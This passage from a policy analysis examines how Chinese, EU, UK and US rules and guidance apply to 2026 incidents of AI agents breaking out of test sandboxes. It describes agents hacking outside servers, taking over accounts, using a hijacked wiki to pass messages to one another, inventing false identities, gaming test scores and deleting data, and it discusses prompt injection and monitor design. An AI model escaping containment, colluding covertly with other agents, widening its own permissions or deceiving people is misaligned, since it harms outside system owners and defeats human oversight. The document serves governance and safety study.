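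No company is publicly known to have been penalised under the Opinions for what its agent did, and the Opinions do not provide for penalties. The closest thing to enforcement came on 15 July, when separate, binding measures on human-like AI services took effect. *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (科技日报, 2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest AI platforms, withdrew their custom agents that day. Users had built many of these agents as characters with personalities and long memories. Doubao attributed the withdrawal to a product adjustment, although the date suggests that the new measures played a part. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says the measures do not apply to agents that carry out tasks without continuing emotional interaction, so they would not cover an agent that books travel or one that hacks.

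For now, older laws would apply to a company whose agent causes harm. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by Chinese lawyers, lists possible claims for breach of contract and for failure to protect data or set reasonable limits on an agent's permissions. China's criminal code punishes breaking into computer systems, but it generally requires intent unless a provision covers negligence, so it may have the same gap as criminal law in the United States.

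### How well the Opinions fit the incidents

The Opinions mainly address the risk that an agent will act against its own user. That was a reasonable priority in May. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) describes agents that changed system permissions at night, diverted a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency and emptied a security chief's mailbox. In each case, the victim was the agent's own operator or a member of the operator's staff.

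Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it. OpenAI's agents would have broken item 6, but only because they exceeded OpenAI's authorisation by going beyond the task it had set. If OpenAI had told them to fetch the answers from Hugging Face's servers, they would have stayed within that authorisation, and only the general condition that decisions comply with the law would have counted against them. Item 10 mentions automated attacks, but as something people use agents to do, which describes the hacker who used Claude to attack Mexican government networks better than it describes OpenAI's test.

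The documents that have legal force, or may gain it, also set no specific rules for testing unreleased models. The Opinions call for safety throughout research and development but give companies no specific duties during testing. The mandatory standard will cover products and services for the public, and the MIIT notice covers devices, so neither would cover a research prototype like OpenAI's.

The incidents also weaken an argument that Geopolitechs attributes to many Chinese experts. These experts think American fears about runaway agents are overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. OpenAI's agents got round the limit on their network access, and the company could not switch them off until it noticed what they were doing.

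### What Chinese officials and scholars have said since

Chinese officials took up the problem within weeks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, focused more on the threat from abroad, warning that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

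TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released two weeks after Wang's warning, describes models that exploited flaws in their test environments to raise their scores and broke into real outside systems. It does not name OpenAI. It also lists the risk that an agent with a legitimate task will independently form the intention to attack and carry out the attack. The Opinions had not clearly identified this risk. TC260 was classifying risks, so it did not have to decide whether a court could attribute the agent's intention to a company.

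The framework has an appendix on managing agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, compares this to managing staff. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk operations. When the operator retires an agent, someone revokes its credentials and stops any processes it has left running. A thorough cleanup might have helped at AISI, where later agents found and reused accounts and notes that an earlier one had abandoned, but AISI would have had to search outside websites as well as its own machines. Approval of risky operations would have done less at Hugging Face, because the agents there acted without requesting it.

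*自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) reports a "four nos" principle that one speaker proposed at a national computing conference in October. Under it, AI may plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own evolution, acquire more resources or widen its own permissions. OpenAI's agents did the last two when they took over outside accounts and gained administrator rights. At the same conference, Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua, described a student who told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

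Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so it must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind the agent. He wants agents to have traceable identities so that investigators can find those responsible. His answer leaves open how to divide responsibility among several parties, which Chinese developers may soon need to know. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around an AISI testing sandbox, according to researchers cited by Reuters. Moonshot had trained the model, but AISI, a British government body, was running the test.

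## Duties on companies in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law mostly gives companies duties according to their role, rather than listing what agents may and may not do. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI model or system and put it on the EU market, from *deployers*, who use a system under their own authority. The provider is usually the developer, and the deployer is usually the operator. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's model is the provider of the agent, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe that sell there. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers the Act's general definitions of AI systems and models broad enough to cover them.

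A duty to look for risks and reduce them can cover behaviour that nobody thought to list, which is the best reason for legislating this way. Few people drafting a list of forbidden actions in June 2026 would have included leaving messages on a server for software packages, as OpenAI's agents did. But the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already listed collusion between AI systems as a source of risk, and it called for testing models with the kinds of tools an agent would have. A developer that followed the code carefully had reason to ask what hundreds of agents with one shared login might do together. The duty also applies before anyone suffers harm. A regulator can demand a company's risk assessment without waiting for a victim to sue, and need not prove that anyone intended a break-in.

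### Prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act contains a short list of forbidden practices. It bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it bans social scoring. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists several uses of biometric data, such as inferring a person's religion or political opinions, and most live biometric identification by police in public places. Since 2 December 2026 the list has also covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people who have not consented.

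These bans cover what companies and authorities do to people with AI. They do not cover breaking into a computer, whether or not somebody ordered it. EU countries punish hacking under their criminal laws.

Of the AI Act's bans, the one on manipulation comes closest to covering one of the 2026 incidents, in which an agent invented false identities during AISI's test. It prohibits deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and according to an explanatory passage in the Act, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. The ban might therefore cover an agent that tricked a programmer into accepting malicious code. However, the programmer in AISI's test refused the code, and the test took place outside the EU.

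### When an agent counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's detailed duties for AI systems apply only to systems it classifies as *high-risk*. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. Like China's tiers, this test depends more on an agent's use than on its powers, so an agent that sorts job applications is high-risk even if it has access to very little.

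General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users decide what they are for. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

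The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, make it accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to monitor the system and keep its logs. If a customer adapts a general agent for a high-risk use, the customer legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

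None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June, and the package took effect on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems and the new ban.

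| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original Article 5 prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
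| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Loss of control and cyber risk

For the 2026 incidents, the rules on models matter more than the rules on systems. A general-purpose model has *systemic risk* if it is about as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

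- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders

The code of practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm might happen and estimates how bad it would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards could include changing the model's training or limiting the actions it can take.

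The code is voluntary but works much like a safe harbour, because companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began during adversarial testing, which the EU AI Act requires. A company cannot learn how well a model hacks without letting it try, so the required testing creates some of the risk that the Act also requires companies to reduce. Like other legal standards, the Act leaves each company to reconcile these two duties, and the regulator judges the result afterwards.

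### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

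These definitions are hard to apply when an agent does something alarming but the harm is slight or unclear. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. The Commission would not say when it received the report.

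In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI filed no formal report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required one. Euractiv, which broke the story in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, is more cautious because the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require a report. A rule that named the triggering action, such as any uninstructed access to an outside system, would be clearer, but it would also produce many reports about trivial events.

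### Does the Act cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

Whether the Act covers the intrusion depends largely on its exemption for research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research prototype that it never meant to release, so it has a straightforward defence. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

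The Commission disagrees, but its officials have put their position in different ways. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports one as saying that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, the Act did not yet apply when OpenAI judged its sandbox safe and resumed testing on 7 July, so that decision could not have breached it. This is a difficulty, because the decision was OpenAI's most obvious failure, if it was a failure.

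The Commission's other formulation avoids this problem. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it names a model's *development* as a possible source of risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover a model they keep in-house.

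Recital 97 of the Act, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them, supports both sides. It excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. It also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's agents copied a private file from a Hugging Face user's account, so the company could not easily rely on that second exclusion. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

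The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that OpenAI's test became such a test when the agents reached the internet. This argument is weaker, because the Act's definition seems to describe trials that a company plans to hold outside the laboratory.

The case would be simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out a smaller part of the intrusion. OpenAI sells a version of that model, so it already had duties for it and could not call it just a research project. OpenAI might still argue that the tested version, which lacked the usual protections, was not the product it sells.

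If the Act does apply, the AI Office would be in charge. National regulators enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems that a company builds on its own model. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach 7% of turnover.

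Withdrawing a prototype that was never on sale would achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also claim to have shut down the model involved and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. This would be an action rule imposed on one company after an accident.

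OpenAI could also argue that a fine for what it did in July 2026 would be retroactive. The duties already applied then, but the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August, three weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI could not use this defence for a misleading answer to a later request from the AI Office, or for safeguards that were still inadequate in August.

### What the AI Office has done

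OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their first incidents before announcing them, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office used its new investigatory powers for the first time, sending two sets of formal requests for information. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

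On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the requests to advanced developers cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

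In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its unnamed sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would require the broader reading of the Act. They also said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was studying the replies. By early December it had announced no proceedings or fines over the incidents.

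### Whether the rules fit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's basic assumptions, that a company can define a system before release, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party's role is clear, suit ordinary software better than agents. They give the example of Claude running an office shop. It found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The agent did much of the job competently, but nobody could have used that to predict where it would fail.

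The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, which many agent tasks lack. Consistency usually means that accuracy or robustness stays steady over time, so it has the same limits. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act describes it mainly as resistance to faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. An agent that reaches its goal by an unwanted route, as OpenAI's agents did when they entered Hugging Face, is not faulty in this sense.

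Gardhouse and colleagues also object to how the Act divides duties between companies. The deployer chooses an agent's tools, accounts and permissions, yet has the lightest duties. The model's developer knows most about the model's weaknesses, but can meet its duty to inform customers with general warnings, and customers have few ways to demand more. Gardhouse and colleagues view the code of practice more favourably because it requires realistic tests and repeated assessment. However, its safeguards work best against a single harmful request or action, and they doubt that these would stop an agent that drifts into a bad strategy over a long task.

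This criticism is stronger for the high-risk rules than for the duties on models. The high-risk rules will not apply for another year and would not have covered a hacking test anyway. But the broad duty to reduce loss of control covers what went wrong at OpenAI, if it applies to testing at all.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe, makes the related argument that Europe has enough regulation but that it fits agents badly, because lawmakers had human attackers and unchanging software in mind. Certification checks a product before it enters the market, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, data and people it encounters afterwards. EU cybersecurity law concentrates on keeping intruders out, but an agent already has permission to be inside. In one of the paper's examples, nobody broke in, but a bug led Microsoft's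 Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks despite settings meant to prevent this.

Csernatoni and Pawlak propose continuous monitoring, logs of agents' actions, reports of failures, ways to suspend an agent and clear limits on what it may do. Those limits would bring rules on actions back into a system that had mostly avoided them. They would also place more of the burden on deployers, particularly in critical sectors. Their paper appeared on 6 July, two days before the agents at OpenAI broke out, and it focuses mainly on agents that an attacker redirects after deployment. Rules for deployers alone would not cover a developer's private test, but the same monitoring and power to suspend would have been useful there too.

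Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier calls the EU's AI rules "fully fit for purpose" in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and says the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, reply that the rules do not cover testing and that the EU has shelved a separate law on AI liability. Benifei also wants more staff for the AI Office, which has about 125. Even a well-designed duty to assess risk depends on officials who are able to judge the assessments.

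### Other EU laws

Since 2013 an EU directive has required member states to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems. Prosecutors would therefore have much the same trouble with intent as in the United States. The directive also makes a company liable if its poor supervision allowed someone under its authority to commit the crime for its benefit, but a person must still have committed the crime.

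The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may be more useful. It has no general exemption for testing, and regulators can fine a company for negligence alone. If the files that OpenAI's agents copied contained Europeans' personal data, a regulator could ask what legal basis the company had for taking it. The main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to process the data, so OpenAI could answer that it never decided to collect it.

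Some cybersecurity duties fall on the victim. The NIS2 Directive requires companies in important sectors to manage their own cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. A company attacked by an agent may therefore have to report the break-in before anyone knows who sent the agent.

A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. Gori notes that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether that defence is enough or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent the escape.

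### Knowledge and intent in UK law

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main hacking statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorised when the person neither controls access to the material nor has consent from someone who does.

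The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so someone who released an agent wanting it to break in wherever it could would be guilty. AISI's staff also caused computers to act and wanted access, but only to simulated networks that the institute owned. They neither intended nor knew of any access to outsiders' systems. AISI is part of a government department, and the Crown is generally immune from prosecution, although individual officials are not.

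A more serious offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. A company that carelessly let its agents damage a stranger's server would therefore not commit this offence either, if nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

Data protection law again has a lower threshold. In the UK it is a crime to knowingly *or recklessly* obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it, though the only penalty is a fine. This offence would apply more readily to a case in which an agent copied customer records than to AISI's worst case, in which the agent tried to plant code.

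### The position of UK regulators

Before the incidents, four British regulators set out their thinking in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The regulators, which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications, agree that existing law already covers agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it. A single shopping assistant could fall under several of these regulators at once, for example if it mishandled personal data and misled customers about prices.

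Like the EU, the forum starts from general duties, but it also recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before acting. It does not specify those thresholds, and it states that the paper does not indicate any member's current or future policy. A company could not rely on the paper as a defence or be penalised by a regulator for ignoring it.

The paper's examples, such as an assistant that leaks credentials from an inbox or refuses someone a refund, mostly concern an agent's own users and customers. If an agent attacks a stranger's server, the stranger has no contract with the operator and may not be able to turn to any of the four regulators, unless the agent took personal data or the operator belongs to a regulated industry.

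The forum has since requested evidence on how to verify that an agent has authority to act for its user, and the request closed on 14 August (Wright, 2026, *AI Round-Up*). Such checks would help a bank decide whether a customer had really sent the agent that is trying to make a payment, but they would not establish whether the owner of any other system had agreed to give the agent access.

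## Voluntary guidance in the United States, Singapore and Japan

The Trump administration has published advice and collected promises from AI companies instead of asking Congress for binding rules. Supporters argue that AI changes faster than statutes can. The EU's duties on high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, and developers will have replaced their models several times by then. By contrast, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, three American agencies published detailed advice on agents that exceed their limits.

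Mistakes in advice also do less harm. Companies can ignore a useless precaution that an agency recommends until the agency corrects the next version, but if a statute requires it, they have to keep paying for it until Congress acts. Engineers may also speak more openly to an agency that cannot fine them. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for flexible, voluntary rules in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

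These are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute, but weaker reasons to have no statute. Congress could require companies to follow the practices an agency currently recommends and let the agency update them, though this would give officials more power over companies. China's planned mandatory standard for agents would work similarly.

### The June order and the unpublished framework

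ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* reports that Trump objects to tighter regulation mainly because he believes it could slow economic growth and weaken the United States in competition with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as his AI adviser, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that Sacks warned the president against a voluntary scheme because he thought it would slow American companies.

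Trump signed that scheme into effect by executive order on 2 June. The administration had become worried about models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The order asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and the companies had wanted 14.

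To choose the models, several agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say on which ones the framework covers, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing system, so a developer may refuse to take part and release its model anyway. Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and might attract national security scrutiny. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the order but wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases.

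The administration finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published it in September. Other companies therefore cannot learn from the practices in it, and the public cannot check whether the participants follow them. Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because publishing it could show attackers what the models can do.

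The framework would also have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion. Its review takes place shortly before a company releases a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind most of the attack.

### The "morally binding" pledge

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

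1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer includes a promise that companies will ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this is stricter than a duty of reasonable care, because a company breaks the promise whenever a model hacks in an unintended way, however careful the company was. But "unintended" refers to the company's intentions, not to whether the system's owner authorised the access. A company would arguably not break the promise if its agent entered a stranger's server because the operator told it to.

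The pledge creates no penalties and gives the government no new powers. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* describes "morally binding" as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. That pressure works only if outsiders hear about failures, but according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*, the companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings.

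The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The document says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the wording on hacking to the incidents that three signatories had disclosed.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they had written "artificial intelligence". The order covers official correspondence and policy documents but does not change the wording of statutes. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people, as in the debate over the Sanders and Casar bill. In recent American guidance, "SI agent" means the same as "AI agent".

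### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. It also defines a *control incident* as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or to keep people in control.

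The agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as *significant*. They name the type of action and its effects as factors in an incident's severity, but leave a common severity score to future work. Until then, they ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so two companies could classify the same behaviour differently.

An *uninstructed* action is one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. This distinguishes the 2026 incidents from attacks that people order. If an agent breaks into a competitor's network because its operator told it to, that is a cyberattack but not a control incident.

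The limits can be *explicit or implicit*, so an agent can break one even if its operator did not foresee and prohibit the action. OpenAI's agents broke an implicit limit when they used a login meant for installing software to leave messages for one another. The action need not involve hacking or affect an outsider. The agencies also mention unauthorised payments, contact with outside parties and moving physical equipment.

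The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both, but an agent that spent its operator's money without permission might cause only a control incident.

A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It may reveal a weakness that a company can fix before an agent exploits it.

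### Difficult cases

In a prompt injection attack, a criminal might hide an instruction on a web page to send out a company's customer list, which the company's research agent then reads and obeys. The agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, because an adversarial source directed it, so it is not in itself a control incident. The invoice request in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

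This makes some sense, because a company that wants to know whether its model exceeds its limits unprompted should separate those cases from ones where a criminal tricked the model. But the customers lose their privacy either way, and the operator may not know at first which kind of case it has. To find out, investigators would need to recover the page and the agent's record of what it read. If the criminal's instruction covered only the customer list and the agent then broke into another server to finish the job, the break-in could still be uninstructed.

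Suppose an operator asks an agent for a sales report and accidentally gives it permission to change the sales database. The agent deletes old records to speed up its calculation. This is a control incident even though the operator made a mistake, because the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness caused by human error.

The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic are harder to classify. The mistaken internet connection let Claude attack a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. Claude arguably exceeded an implicit limit, because everybody meant the exercise to stay inside a simulation, but it also arguably followed the operator's instruction to attack that name. The definition does not specify how far an instruction extends when the person giving it has made a mistake. It is easier to call Claude's action uninstructed in the run where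 it published a malicious package in a public registry.

The last case is an agent that stops before doing harm. An agent that gets out of its sandbox, looks around and returns has still compromised a control, so if the action is significant, it counts as an incident rather than a near miss. The same is true of Google's model, which withdrew after entering real companies' systems. It would usually be a near miss if the agent found the flaw in the sandbox and left it alone, or if a working control blocked it at the boundary.

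A failed attack on an outsider may still be an incident, because the definition depends on whether the operator's limits held. In AISI's test, the open-source maintainer was cautious and refused the malicious code, which prevented harm, but the agent had already gone far beyond its task.

### The ten practices

The agencies group their practices into five stages. National Law Review summarises all ten, and the table gives some of the main steps.

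| Stage | Key practices | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access they need; allow connections only to approved addresses; hold drills; have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent; keep logs out of agents' reach |
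| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Containment and shutdown | Preserve the model and its records; have people verify key facts; stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verification before resuming | Rebuild from clean copies; repair what the agent exploited; replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised; make the reports the law requires; share further details voluntarily |

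Some of this advice is ordinary computer security, and the agencies openly build on NIST's existing guidance. For agents specifically, they advise operators to design defences that assume agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes, and to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. They also advise operators who use AI to help investigate an incident to include models from outside the model family involved.

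The advice on recovery deals with a problem that conventional software does not have. If an incident happens during training, the training process may reward the model for what it did, and a poorly designed correction could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The agencies therefore ask companies to design a recovery that avoids both outcomes.

The seventh practice is the most relevant to OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July. Under the guidance, the company would have replayed the earlier activity against the repaired package server and recorded why it accepted the remaining risk. A replay might have missed the flaw that the agents used next, since nobody at OpenAI knew about it, but it would have required staff to work out what had taken the server down.

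### Scope instead of a list of actions

The guidance leaves operators to define the scope of their agents' actions instead of dividing those actions into allowed and forbidden ones. Their instructions to each agent state its task, any restrictions and the rules of engagement. Operators also define the security boundary that their monitors will watch. A separate policy sets out how operators will respond to particular events.

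According to The Vanguard USA, CISA's guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that test unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. These organisations may need to let an agent attack software to measure how well it does so. Confining the agent to a simulated network would allow such a test, which a general ban on exploiting flaws would prevent.

The weakness is that operators set the standard by which others judge them. A company that writes a broad scope will have fewer control incidents than one that writes a narrow scope, even if their agents behave identically. Implicit limits correct this only partly, because they too depend on what the operator meant. An operator could also include someone else's server in the scope without the owner's consent, and an agent's access to that server would not count as a control incident, because the definition does not depend on consent.

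### Victims and ordinary users of agents

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises NIST's choice of audience for its guidance. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. The guidance is mainly for those training or testing agents, and none of the victims was doing either at the time.

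The guidance helps victims indirectly by recommending that developers notify them, including those whose systems an agent only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. It also recommends that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But these steps depend on the developer, and the guidance has much less advice for a company that finds an unknown agent in its own network.

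Ordinary businesses that use agents have a different complaint. The guidance may apply to them, but a business that rents an agent from a supplier usually controls few of the four things the guidance lists to monitor (the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network). It can, however, see the agent's account. TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credentials and comparing its activity with the logs of the systems it uses, which the agent cannot rewrite. The exclusion of prompt injection also matters more to these businesses than to a laboratory, because their agents read emails and web pages from strangers every day. The gap is real, although Mitiga has an interest in it because it sells security services to such businesses.

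NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists future work, including clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

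### Guidance for organisations that use agents

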